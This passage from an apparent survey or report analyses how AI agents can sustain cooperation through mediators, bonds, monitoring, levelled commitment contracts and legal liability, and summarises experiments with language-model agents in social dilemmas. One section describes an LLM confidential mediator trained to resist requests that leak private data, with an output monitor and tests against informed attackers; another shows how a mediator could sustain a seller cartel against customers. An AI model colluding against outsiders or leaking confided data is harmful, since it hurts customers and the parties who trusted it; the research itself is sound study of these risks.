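Private recommendations work well when the parties mainly need to coordinate, although a leader's private recommendations to its followers did not help the pool in the third section. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, describe two firms whose negotiating agents can communicate in free-form language or in a structured format. The firms get 5 and 3 if both use free-form language, 3 and 5 if both use the structured format, and −2 each if their choices differ. In the equilibrium where the firms randomize independently, each expects only about 0.9.

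A mediator can toss a fair coin and recommend the same format to both firms. A firm that hears "structured" knows that the other has heard the same, so ignoring the advice would give it −2. Each firm therefore follows the recommendation and expects 4. This is a correlated equilibrium, the concept from the third section that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

A comparison in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) shows that handing over the decision is also not enough in the pool, where recommendations fail.

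| What the third party can do | Name for the stable outcomes | Stable outcomes in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend actions, which agents may ignore | Correlated equilibria | Nobody contributes |
| Act for delegators, with the same plan whoever stays out | Coarse correlated equilibria | Nobody contributes |
| Act for delegators, and punish anyone who stays out | Individually rational correlated profiles | Any that give every agent at least 1 |

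So the mediator is effective because it acts differently when an agent hasn't delegated. If it always contributed for its delegators, each could gain 0.7 by leaving, so they all would leave.

Davis and colleagues show how large the difference can be with an example about computing jobs. Ten owners each send a job to one of two machines. The slow machine takes just over a minute however many jobs it gets. The fast machine finishes up to nine jobs instantly but takes a minute if it gets all ten. Each owner prefers the fast machine whatever the others do, so all ten use it and wait a minute. No owner would follow a recommendation to use the slow machine. But a mediator can send one randomly chosen job to the slow machine if all ten owners delegate, and send every delegated job to the fast machine if any owner doesn't. The average wait then falls to about six seconds, and an owner who chose not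 to delegate would wait at least a minute.

### Parties of unequal size

The jobs in that example are all the same size, and for equal jobs a mediator can always achieve the lowest total delay. Davis and colleagues found that a mediator cannot always do so when sizes differ. With two unequal jobs and delays proportional to load, the best mediated equilibrium can be about 21 per cent worse than the optimum. With arbitrary delays, the worst case is no better than without a mediator.

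The pool has the same weakness. Suppose one of the ten agents holds five units and the others hold one each. If everybody contributed everything, the pool would give each agent 4.2 units, so the large agent would refuse the all-or-nothing rule and keep its 5. The mediator could instead contribute three of the large agent's five units and all of the others' units. The large agent would then end up with 5.6 and the others with 3.6 each, for a total of 38 instead of the possible 42. If the mediator contributed a fourth unit, the large agent would end up with only 4.9 and would leave.

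Side payments could recover the rest. If everyone contributed everything and the nine small agents each paid the large one 0.2, the large agent would get 6 and the small ones would get 4 each. A mediator that only takes actions can't arrange these payments, so groups of very unequal agents may need both a mediator and a contract.

### Mediating the choice of agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that third parties should intervene even before AI agents meet, when firms decide which model to use, how to instruct it and which tools to give it. Each firm's best choice depends on what the others deploy, so these decisions are also a game, and its equilibrium can leave every firm worse off than another outcome would. In their example, two firms' agents bargain over a contract. Each firm can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and firm 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens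 its bargaining position. In equilibrium, both use cheap models, firm 2 adds the tool, and each firm gets a payoff of 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, they would have received 3.91 and 4.23.

They discuss four remedies: banning some options, paying for good choices, recommending choices, and controlling what information the firms receive. Payments can cost the mediator little or nothing. In the earlier example of the two formats, a mediator could promise firm 1 a bonus of 6 if it picks free-form language and firm 2 doesn't. Free-form language is then best for firm 1 whatever firm 2 does, so firm 2 picks it too, and the mediator never pays. But as Tennenholtz notes, a mediator can get a result without paying only if that result is already an equilibrium. Full contribution to the pool isn't one, so the mediator would have to pay each agent at least 0.7, or 7 in all.

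None of the four involves acting for those who delegate, and the contract example shows what this could add. If the platform bans the price tool, both firms still choose cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but firm 2 gets slightly less than its earlier 3.90. Suppose a mediator instead deploys expensive models without the tool if both firms delegate, and deploys the delegator's original choice if only one does. Both firms then gain by delegating. The total is 8.14, which is lower than under the ban, but neither firm has to be forced.

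Madmon and Tennenholtz consider the objection that markets may correct themselves and that a badly designed intervention could do harm. They answer that researchers should develop ways to tell when mediation is needed. They also consider the complaint that mediation may take from some parties to benefit others, and reply that designers can require that nobody loses. Both replies describe work still to do, though voluntary delegation already meets the requirement that nobody loses for the parties in the game, since any of them can refuse to delegate.

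### Language models as confidential mediators

A mediator in the everyday sense listens to each side in private and helps them find a deal, but doesn't act for anyone. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, proposes that a capable model could take this role of trusted third party. Cryptography can already compute some functions of private data without revealing the data, but it can't handle tasks that need broad understanding of text. The model would work under constraints on its inputs and outputs, with explicit control of where information flows, and would keep nothing afterwards.

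Suppose a seller will accept no less than 40 and a buyer will pay no more than 60. Neither wants to reveal its limit, because the other would then hold out for it. Each could instead tell the model its limit, and the model would announce a price of 50, halfway between the two. Neither side then has to reveal its limit to the other, but each is still tempted to lie to the model. If the seller claims its limit is 55, the price rises to 57.5. The buyer can likewise lower the price by understating its limit, and if both exaggerate, they may miss the deal.

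Running the model on trusted hardware doesn't stop it from leaking secrets in its answers. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype that tries to prevent this. They trained the model to resist requests that would make it repeat private details, and added a monitor that rewrites any answer that still reveals them. In one example, two parties compare confidential lists of suspicious bank accounts to learn which kinds of fraud appear on both, without showing each other the entries. They report negligible leakage, even against attackers who knew the defences, and a performance loss of less than six percentage points on other tasks. Existing cryptographic methods for running such models take hundreds of seconds per token (a fragment of text). The parties still have to trust the chip's maker, and Duddu and He leave out attacks that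 infer secrets from physical traces of the computation.

Some information leaks through the mediator's answer itself. If the buyer can ask repeatedly whether a given offer would succeed, seven yes-or-no replies are enough to find the seller's limit to the nearest unit between 0 and 100. The mediator could limit this by allowing only one attempt. Having more parties also helps, because a refusal in a ten-party negotiation doesn't reveal who refused unless the other nine share what they know.

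An agent also needs to know whether the confidential setting is real before it reveals anything. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) sets up negotiations over an invention, where the inventor risks giving the idea away by describing it. The system erases the messages if the talks fail, and releases the terms and the invention's details together if they succeed. In one version, the agents are told that no such protection exists. In another, they read a text claiming that it does, and in a third, they also have a tool for checking the hardware's evidence. The text alone gives an agent no more assurance than a promise would.

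Confidential mediation can help ten agents find terms that all would accept, but it doesn't make them comply. In the pool, everyone already knows that full contribution is good for the group. The agents would still need a contract or a mediator that acts for them.

### Who writes the rule

Many rules for the pool attract all ten agents. Under one such rule, the mediator would contribute for four agents and let the other six keep their units. The four would get 1.2 each and the six 2.2 each. Every agent would still prefer to delegate, because it gets only 1 if the mediator withholds. Whoever writes the rule can therefore decide who gains most. An agent could also bind itself to delegate only under a rule that favours it, which would restart the commitment race.

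In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, the agents choose a mediator by vote. Each agent proposes one and can vote for as many proposals as it likes. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. A proposal that exploits four of ten agents is then unlikely to beat one that gives everyone 3, but six agents that agreed beforehand could outvote the other four.

A mediator may also have aims of its own. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg assume nothing about its objective, and their condition for stability requires only that the mediator leave each party at least what it could secure alone. In the pool, a mediator could charge each agent 1.9 of its 3, and all ten would still gain by delegating. One mediator serving many groups could collect a great deal of money and information this way.

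Competition between mediators would limit the fee but make unanimity harder. If two mediators offer the same all-or-nothing rule and each of the ten agents picks one at random, the chance that all ten pick the same one is 1 in 512. The mediators could agree to count each other's delegators, but they would then be acting as one and might also agree on fees.

A single mediator is also a single point of failure. If it breaks down before contributing, all ten agents get at most what they would have had without it. Corruption is worse, because the mediator could secretly withhold one favoured agent's contribution, much as a bribed registry could list a free-rider as a contributor. The best safeguard for the pool is to give the mediator no discretion. Its rule is short enough to write as a smart contract that every agent can read. A language model that judges each case on its merits could handle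 agreements that no short rule covers, but the agents could not tell from its code what it would do for them.

### Collusion against outsiders

People outside the game can't protect themselves by refusing to delegate. The pool's payoffs could also describe ten sellers, where "contributing" means keeping prices high at the customers' expense. Without a mediator, each seller does best to undercut the others, and customers benefit. A mediator that keeps prices high if all ten delegate, and cuts them if anyone stays out, would sustain the cartel. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest treating affected outsiders as parties to the game, but the sellers have no reason to choose a mediator that does this.

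Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg work out when the outcome a regulator wants is the only one that even the strongest mediator can sustain. After suitable rescaling of the payoffs, that outcome must have the highest total, and each party must be able to secure its payoff from that outcome by playing its part, whatever the others do. In the sellers' game, each high price adds 2 to the sellers' total, so a regulator would have to fine each seller more than 2 for keeping its price high, whereas no fine would be needed without a mediator. With that fine, any collusive plan would leave at least one seller with less than the 1 it could secure by undercutting, so that seller would refuse to delegate.

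In many two-party contests for a prize, such as research races, the rivals might like to agree on low effort. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove for broad classes of these contests that a mediator can't sustain such an agreement if it can't punish a party that stays out. For these contests, regulators may therefore find it easier to limit how a mediator responds to parties that stay out than to ban delegation altogether. But the same limit would prevent the ten agents from sustaining full contribution to the pool.

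## Detecting a breach and making it costly

A mediator or a deposit contract enforces an agreement by holding the agents' units. But agents often promise things they can't hand over in advance, such as future work or the use of a machine they still control. An agent can sign such an agreement and then withhold what it promised, so the others have to rely on a penalty. The penalty must be larger when they are less likely to notice the breach.

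### How large a bond to post

A *bond* is money that a party deposits and loses if someone shows that it broke the agreement. Let g be what the party gains by breaching, p the chance that the others detect the breach, and B the bond. The party gains g for certain and loses B with probability p, so breaching doesn't pay if p × B is at least g. The smallest bond that is enough is therefore

B = g / p.

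Withholding from the ten-agent pool gains 0.7. If a monitor catches half of all breaches, each agent must post 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4.

| Chance of detection | Bond with ten agents | Bond with a hundred agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.94 |
| 0.1 | 7.00 | 9.70 |
| 0.01 | 70.00 | 97.00 |

The number of agents makes little difference if the chance of detection stays the same, but a monitor with a fixed budget catches a smaller share of breaches in a larger group. If it can inspect five agents per round, chosen at random, it catches half of the breaches among ten agents and a twentieth among a hundred. The required bond rises from 1.4 to 19.4, which an agent with only one unit is unlikely to be able to post.

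Wrong accusations raise the required bond further. If the monitor also accuses a contributor with probability f, withholding increases the chance of losing the bond by only p − f, and the formula becomes g / (p − f). With p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the bond is 1.75. Even if all ten agents contribute, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one loses its bond in a given round.

A sufficient bond also makes the other agents much easier to predict. In the third section, an agent choosing a threshold had to consider 92,378 cases. With the bond, it only has to check that each of the other nine would expect to lose more than it gains from a breach. It doesn't need to know what they expect of one another, since contributing is best for each of them whatever the rest do. It also doesn't need their exact payoffs, only the most that any of them could gain. The check can fail if an agent has a hidden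 reason to breach. If a rival secretly pays an agent 0.5 to withhold, the agent's gain rises to 1.2, and a bond of 1.4 no longer deters it.

### Who watches whom

If every pair of agents has a link for observing each other, n agents need n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 45 for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred. A central monitor needs only one link per agent, so ten agents need 10 links and a hundred need 100.

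The extra links can improve detection. If each of nine observers independently has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a breach, the chance that at least one notices is 61 per cent, and a bond of 1.15 is enough. With only one such observer, the bond would have to be 7. In practice, observers that run the same model may miss the same things, and each may rely on the others to keep watch.

Agents could skip monitoring and look only at what they receive from the pool. When one agent withholds, each of the others gets r/n less, which is 0.3 in a group of ten and 0.03 in a group of a hundred. Suppose the pool's yield varies, so that a full share averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. An agent in the group of ten that receives 2.7 can't tell whether somebody withheld or the yield was low that round.

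This example assumes that the variation follows a bell curve and that an alarm sounds whenever a share falls below the midpoint between the two averages. With ten agents, the alarm sounds 69 per cent of the time when one agent withholds and 31 per cent of the time when nobody does. With a hundred agents, the figures are 52 and 48 per cent, which is little better than chance. If the same agent withheld in every round, it would take about 11 rounds of data to reduce the rates of missed breaches and false alarms to 5 per cent each with ten agents, and about 1,100 rounds with a hundred.

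Even a reliable alarm doesn't show which agent withheld, so the only possible penalty is a fine on everyone. The money has to leave the group, because sharing it out would return it to those who paid. With ten agents, withholding raises the chance of an alarm by 38 percentage points, so the fine has to be about 1.8. Each agent then loses an average of 0.56 per round to false alarms, but is still better off than if nobody contributed. With a hundred agents, the fine has to be about 24, and false alarms cost far more than the pool produces. An alarm set off only by very large shortfalls would sound less often, but the fines would have to be far larger still.

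### Who pays for punishing

Enforcement benefits everyone in the group, so agents can free-ride on it too, which is called *second-order free-riding*. Suppose that proving a breach costs 0.5, and that the nine other agents share the forfeited bond of 1.4. Each receives about 0.16, so none gains by bringing the case alone. If the agents foresee this, they should set p close to zero when they calculate the bond, however easy it is to see who withheld.

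If the contract paid out the whole bond, whoever proved the breach would make a profit of 0.9. But an agent that plans to withhold could have an outside accomplice bring the case and return the money. Together they would lose only the 0.5 it costs to prove the breach, which is less than the 0.7 gained by withholding. Destroying part of each forfeited bond would prevent this, because only money the pair can't recover deters them.

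Another solution is to pay for enforcement in advance. Each of the ten agents could pay a monitor 0.05 when it signs, and the bonds could be forfeited automatically once the monitor reports a breach. An agent could then avoid paying for enforcement only by refusing the whole contract, which brings back the problem of getting agents to sign. The monitor also needs a reason to do its work. If its fee is fixed and nobody ever breaches, a monitor that doesn't check earns the same fee and files the same reports as one that does. The agents could test the monitor by occasionally staging a breach.

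### Contracts that a party may leave at a price

The penalties discussed so far are meant to prevent breaches, but circumstances change, and a breach that everyone would have wanted to prevent at signing may later be the best outcome. A contract could list what each party must do in every future event, but the parties may not know all the possible events, there may be too many combinations to list, and a party may lie about an event that only it observes.

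*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes a simpler arrangement for automated negotiation. In a *levelled commitment contract*, each party may leave at any time, without proving that anything has changed, by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. The size of the penalty sets the level of commitment, from none when it is zero to full when it is so high that nobody would pay it.

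In their example, a buyer needs a task done and a supplier can do it. Before the work starts, the buyer will find another supplier at a price between 0 and 100, and the supplier will find another buyer at a price between 0 and 110, with every amount equally likely. The buyer expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the supplier expects to earn 55, so no binding price suits both. They can still agree on a price of 52.5 if the buyer may cancel by paying 30 and the supplier by paying 20. Each then cancels only for an unusually good offer. The buyer expects to pay about 45.8 overall and the supplier to earn about 61.7, so both gain.

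Each party has a reason to wait for the other to leave, because the one that leaves pays a penalty. Suppose the supplier, which must announce its decision first, gets an outside offer of 80. If it leaves, it keeps 60 after the penalty, more than the contract's 52.5. But if it stays, there is a 22.5 per cent chance that the buyer will leave, and the supplier would then get both the 80 and the buyer's penalty of 30. The supplier therefore expects about 65 from staying, so it stays. It leaves only for offers above 87, although any offer above 72.5 would beat the contract price after the penalty. As a result, the parties sometimes keep a contract that both would be better off leaving.

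Despite this waiting, Sandholm and Lesser prove that for any binding contract there is a levelled one that leaves both parties better off, if either might receive an outside offer better than what the other expects to get elsewhere. Their proof covers two parties that know how likely each offer is. *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (Andersson and Sandholm, 2001) reports simulations of agents making many contracts, in which low but nonzero penalties worked best.

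The ten-agent pool shows how to set the penalty. An agent that withholds its unit reduces the payoff of each of the other nine by 0.3, or 2.7 in total. If it has to pay them 2.7, they lose nothing, and it will withhold only if the unit is worth more than 3 elsewhere, which is the total the pool would produce from it. A penalty of 0.9 would deter ordinary free-riding, but an agent with an outside use worth 1.5 would still withhold. It would gain 0.3 after paying the penalty, while the others would lose 1.8 even after receiving it.

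An agent that can leave openly by paying 2.7 may still prefer to withhold its contribution in secret. If others detect secret breaches half the time, the bond it forfeits when caught must exceed 2.7 / 0.5 = 5.4 for leaving openly to cost less. So a bond of 1.4 is enough to make an agent contribute in ordinary times, but not to make it announce its departure when its circumstances change.

### When one party's exit leads to others

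In a larger group, it is more likely that every agent waits for someone else to pay to end the contract. Suppose each agent's unit becomes worth 4 elsewhere, so all ten would gain 1 if the contract ended. The contract ends for everybody once anyone leaves, and whoever leaves pays 0.9 to the rest. In the equilibrium where all the agents leave with the same probability, the contract ends only 11 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent if there were two agents. A clause that ends the contract without charge if all ten vote for it would solve this, since agents pay nothing to vote.

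One agent's exit can also lead to breaches of other contracts. Each agent in the pool may have promised a customer a job that needs its full 3 hours of computing time. If one agent leaves, the other nine each receive 2.7 hours, and all nine may have to abandon their jobs and pay their own penalties. Their customers may also have made promises that depended on those jobs. The departing agent's penalty prevents these further breaches only if the other nine can use it to buy the missing hours in time.

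Sandholm and Lesser describe such chains as a way to search for better arrangements. An agent can accept a contract that loses money on its own, look for others that make it worthwhile, and leave if it doesn't find them. This lets agents build a deal among many parties out of two-party contracts. But agents may also go in circles, leaving contracts and then making identical ones again. To limit this, Sandholm and Lesser suggest penalties that start low and rise with time, so that agents rarely leave contracts late. The penalties have to depend partly on a shared clock, because short-sighted agents can still loop forever if each contract's penalty depends only on its own age.

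Higher penalties also leave an agent with less to predict. If any of ten contracts might collapse, the agent has to consider 1,024 combinations of surviving contracts. Once the penalties are high enough that nobody will leave, it only has to consider the one in which all ten survive.

### Whether a penalty affects an AI agent

The bond formula assumes that the party deciding whether to breach cares about losing the bond. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that AI agents do, and quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey: "robots don't necessarily care about money". Developers could build agents that care about their own funds, but those agents would then have interests that conflict with those of the people they work for. The penalty therefore has to fall on the operator, who can replace the agent or change its instructions.

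Kolt also points out that AI agents often fail through incompetence, where a human agent might fail through disloyalty. A bond just large enough to deter deliberate breaches does little to prevent such failures. When an agent fails to contribute by mistake, a bond of 1.4 costs its operator 0.7 on average, but the operator also gains 0.7 from the withheld contribution, so it has no reason to pay for a more reliable agent. With a bond of 5.4, each failure costs the operator 2 on balance, the same amount the group as a whole loses.

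When agents appoint other agents, it is harder to find out who is responsible for a breach. Under the American common law of agency, an agent normally needs its principal's consent to appoint a subagent, and is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. These rules assume that the agent is a legal person. If a language model hires a second one and the second fails to deliver, the injured party has to trace the failure back to a person or company.

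### Who is liable for an agent's contract

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that AI agents "cannot pay fines or damages, and they cannot appear in court". Courts therefore have to decide whether an agent's actions bind somebody else, and in most cases they will probably decide that they do. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software agents to form a contract with each other even if no person reviewed it. A US federal statute also protects contracts made by electronic agents, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person who would be bound. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) notes that this condition leaves courts room to decide when an action is attributable.

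UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) is a template that the United Nations' trade law commission offers to national legislatures. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. If three operators run the ten agents, those three are answerable for what the agents do. States may add an exception for when the user couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew or should have known this. For example, if an agent with one hour of computing time pledged a thousand, the other agents might be unable to hold its operator to the pledge.

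Because such laws take time to pass, the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are drafting terms that businesses can put in their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the Institute has not adopted, offers several versions. All make the user responsible for what its system does, but each provides some way to object to or escape unexpected outcomes. One version lets the user decide whether to accept such outcomes, so a user could keep the favorable ones and reject the rest. A loose exception also weakens deterrence. If operators could excuse a fifth of detected breaches in the pool as unexpected, the effective chance of detection would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and the bond would have to rise from 1.4 to 1.75.

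A court also needs to know what the agents agreed to. *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, a June 2026 announcement from the American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR), describes one solution, a standard the Association helps to run. The protocol attaches a fingerprint of the exact terms to the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms, so either can later show that its copy matches the fingerprint. The Association acknowledges that this makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. The protocol would help little in a dispute about the pool, where everyone knows the terms and the question is who withheld.

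How courts will treat harder cases is uncertain. Bridget McCormack, who heads the AAA-ICDR, and the law professor David Hoffman expect existing doctrines to produce costly and unpredictable results, according to the organisation's paper *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* (2026). The AAA-ICDR provides dispute resolution and stands to benefit if companies share this worry. Forkast, reporting on the same paper, describes a risk that one flaw in an agent could produce the same unauthorised deal across millions of transactions. A penalty designed for independent breaches would not account for this. Ten agents built on the same model could likewise all breach at once, leaving nobody to compensate the others.

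### What each enforcer can verify and reach

Agents can rely on code, an AI judge, a court or the loss of reputation to penalise a breach. The AI judge is a language model that reads the contract and the evidence, then rules on who broke the contract.

| Enforcer | What it can verify | Whom or what it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Events on its own ledger, such as a deposit | Assets it already holds |
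| AI judge | The contract's text, and the logs and messages it receives | Assets placed under its control, and parties that agreed to accept its rulings |
| Court | Documents and testimony, including evidence it orders a party to produce | The person or company behind the agent, if the claimant can identify it |
| Reputation | Conduct that others noticed and reported | Anyone who needs future partners and can't easily change names |

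Code works best when the promise is simple. If each agent has to deposit a token by a deadline, a smart contract detects every failure, and a bond just above 0.7 is enough. But the contract can't check whether the hour of computing time behind the token was usable. An AI judge could apply a term like "usable", though it may make mistakes, and the parties may write their evidence to mislead it. If it judged every case and was wrong 10 per cent of the time in either direction, the bond would have to be about 0.88. Errors that a party could cause on purpose would do more damage than random ones.

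A court can order payment from property that nobody deposited as a bond. Ordering an agent's operator to pay the other nine the 2.7 they lost in total deters withholding if claims succeed at least 26 per cent of the time. But each of the nine lost only 0.3, so none is likely to sue alone. Common-law courts are also reluctant to enforce an agreed penalty far above the harm done, and the bond formula requires such a penalty when detection is rare. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the bond would be 7, compared with a loss of 2.7.

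A claimant must find the operator before suing. Chan and colleagues propose linking each agent to a legal identity, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. An intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only for legal action. The link could also support reputation, because it would stop an operator from abandoning a bad name and returning under a new one.

Reputation can deter a breach without a bond. If the others can exclude an agent from later pools, it loses 2 for each pool it misses, the difference between 3 and 1. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss from missing a single pool is 1, more than the 0.7 the agent gains by withholding. This deterrent fails when the agent doesn't expect another pool, and it depends on the others reporting what they saw and acting on it. An agent that refuses to deal with an offender also gives up whatever it would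 have earned from the deal, so second-order free-riding can weaken reputation too.

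## What experiments with AI agents have found

A bond deters an agent only if the agent, or whoever runs it, works out that a breach would be unprofitable. Contracts and mediators work only if agents can recognise a good agreement and accept it. Researchers have tested whether agents do these things, using both small agents trained for a single game and language models that read the rules as text.

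### Early tests

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) gave such agents contracts in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. According to Tewolde and colleagues, some versions of these contracts leave only equilibria with the highest total payoff, but can divide that total very unequally. Ivanov and colleagues did similar work with mediators. Contracts and mediators are hard to compare on this evidence because researchers have to build each of these agents for one mechanism. A language model, by contrast, can take part in any game that someone can describe to it.

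Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, offered contracts to GPT-4. They fixed the form of the contract for each game, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. In their version of the common pool, each agent could invest up to 100, and the total was increased by a fifth and split equally. Under the contract, agents that invested less than 100 had to pay. The reported totals imply that there were five players, each of whom would gain 20 if all invested 100.

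The agents gained 12 each on average without contracts and 16.8 with them. Everyone invested in full in 80 per cent of the runs. In one run, an agent rejected the contracts and free-rode, the others began to copy it, and the group gave up on contracts. GPT-4 also invested a good deal without a contract, whereas the newer models in the first section nearly always withheld.

Two details make these results hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues write that a contract needed everyone's consent, but their sample prompt requires only a majority. A majority could impose the contract on a free-rider, which would remove the problem of getting everyone to sign. They also report that contracts raised the total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 20 to 60, but two cooperators would get a total of only 40 under the payoffs in their sample prompt.

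Four agents also played a game called Harvest, in which players pick apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. When a contract fined agents for picking where apples were scarce, the total harvest rose by a third and the apples lasted 18 rounds instead of 13. The agents did worse when they could also choose whom to contract with and for how long, which suggests that GPT-4 handled simple contracts better.

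### Which mechanisms work best

Tewolde and colleagues compared several mechanisms using the same models and games. Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player pool from the first section. The third was the *traveller's dilemma*, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. If both name 5, both get 5, but each can gain by naming a number just below the other's, which leads both down to 2. In the fourth, a *trust game*, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.

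The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers tested every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. They labelled the actions neutrally and left out the names of the games to make the models less likely to repeat textbook answers.

Under *repetition*, the same players had a stated 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and could see the last three rounds. Under *reputation*, players changed partners every round and could see a new partner's recent history. One version also showed the histories of that partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, each player proposed a rule or a set of payments, and the players chose one by approval vote. The winning contract took effect only if every player then accepted it.

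The table shows average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for successful models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' histories too | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, own history only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
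| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Game theory doesn't predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under contracts, mediation, repetition and the fuller version of reputation, and that simple strategies can sustain it. The differences must therefore come from how the models play. Under a good contract, an agent's decision is easy because cooperating is best whatever the others do. Under repetition or reputation, an agent has to interpret what others did and guess how they will respond.

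The models handled reputation especially badly. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, and information about a partner's partners reduced cooperation further. Reputation deters an agent only if others act sensibly on what they learn about it, and these models often didn't. They also could defect against a bad partner but not refuse to play with it, which is a weaker sanction than exclusion.

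Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons the models wrote for their decisions. The most common reasons were the model's own payoff and what would be stable in equilibrium, even when the model cooperated. These reasons may not have produced the decisions, but they fit the models' instructions to maximise their own points.

### What happens when successful models spread

The near-perfect scores in the last column come from a simulation. The six models start with equal shares of a population. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grows if it earns more than average against the current mix and shrinks if it earns less. This imitates operators who switch to models that earn more. The models don't learn, and the simulation reuses the payoffs from the original games.

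Without a mechanism, selection removed the little cooperation there was. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, so the others exploited it and its share fell. With a mediator, GPT-4o did badly because it often failed to delegate. It sometimes worked out that delegating was its best action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". It averaged 0.24 under mediation, while Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged about 0.86. As GPT-4o became rarer, more groups consisted entirely of models that delegated, and the average payoff rose to 1.

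Selection therefore favours cooperation once a mechanism makes it advantageous. But the simulation includes only six general-purpose models, none built to exploit the mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to later work. They also did not apply this test to reputation, because players in that setting keep changing partners and the results don't give a payoff for each fixed combination of models.

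### From two players to three

Comparing the three-player pool with the two-player prisoner's dilemma gives a rough test of the effect of adding a player. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In the pool, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises each of the other two players' payoffs by 0.5. If we double the pool's payoffs, the contributor loses 1 and the others gain 2 in total, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but two players share the gain. The following averages use the same scale from 0 to 1, with all six models equally common.

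| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma, two players | Pool, three players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Reputation, with partners' histories too | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Reputation, own history only | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Every mechanism except contracts did much worse with three players. One reason is that a larger group is more likely to include a weak model. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, and if places are filled at random, 44 per cent of pairs include neither model, compared with only 30 per cent of groups of three. An all-or-nothing mediator withholds for everyone if even one player doesn't delegate. Under repetition, a player in the pool also can't punish one free-rider without hurting the third player. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen also often withheld in the first round, before anyone had given them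 a reason to.

Mediators for the pool were also harder to design. Each proposal stated what the mediator would do if one, two or three players delegated to it, and the mediator had to take the same action for every delegator. To prevent free-riding, it had to contribute when three players delegated and withhold when two did. Delegating was an equilibrium under 80 to 89 per cent of the proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. The rate was about 22 per cent lower in the pool, where proposals by GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed.

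A contract for the pool is easier to get right, because any whole-number charge of 1 or more for withholding is enough. With 94 per cent of the proposed contracts, a player did at least as well by contributing as by withholding, whatever the others did. The players then accepted the winning contract in most cases.

When agents propose designs and vote on them, a larger group can make design easier because only one proposal has to be good. If six in ten mediators worked and proposals were independent, at least one of three would work 94 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten almost always would. But the voters also have to recognise the good proposal. In most cases, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, though the rate for mediators for the pool was outside that range.

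The strong result for contracts is weak evidence of whether ten agents would sign one. With three players and a multiplier of 1.5, two contributors get only 1 each, the same as if nobody contributed, so a player that refuses to sign can't expect the other two to go ahead without it. In the ten-agent pool, the other nine could still get 2.7 each from contributing without it, which makes refusing much more tempting. Players in the experiment also couldn't negotiate a second contract after the first failed.

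### Promises and contracts that take time to carry out

In the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, the contract settled all payments at once. Many real agreements require one party to act first and rely on the other to act later. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game called CT-Bench to study this. Two players cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite one. To step on a tile, a player must give up a chip of the tile's colour. Each player has two green chips, and the rest of their chips are all red for one player and all blue for the other. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

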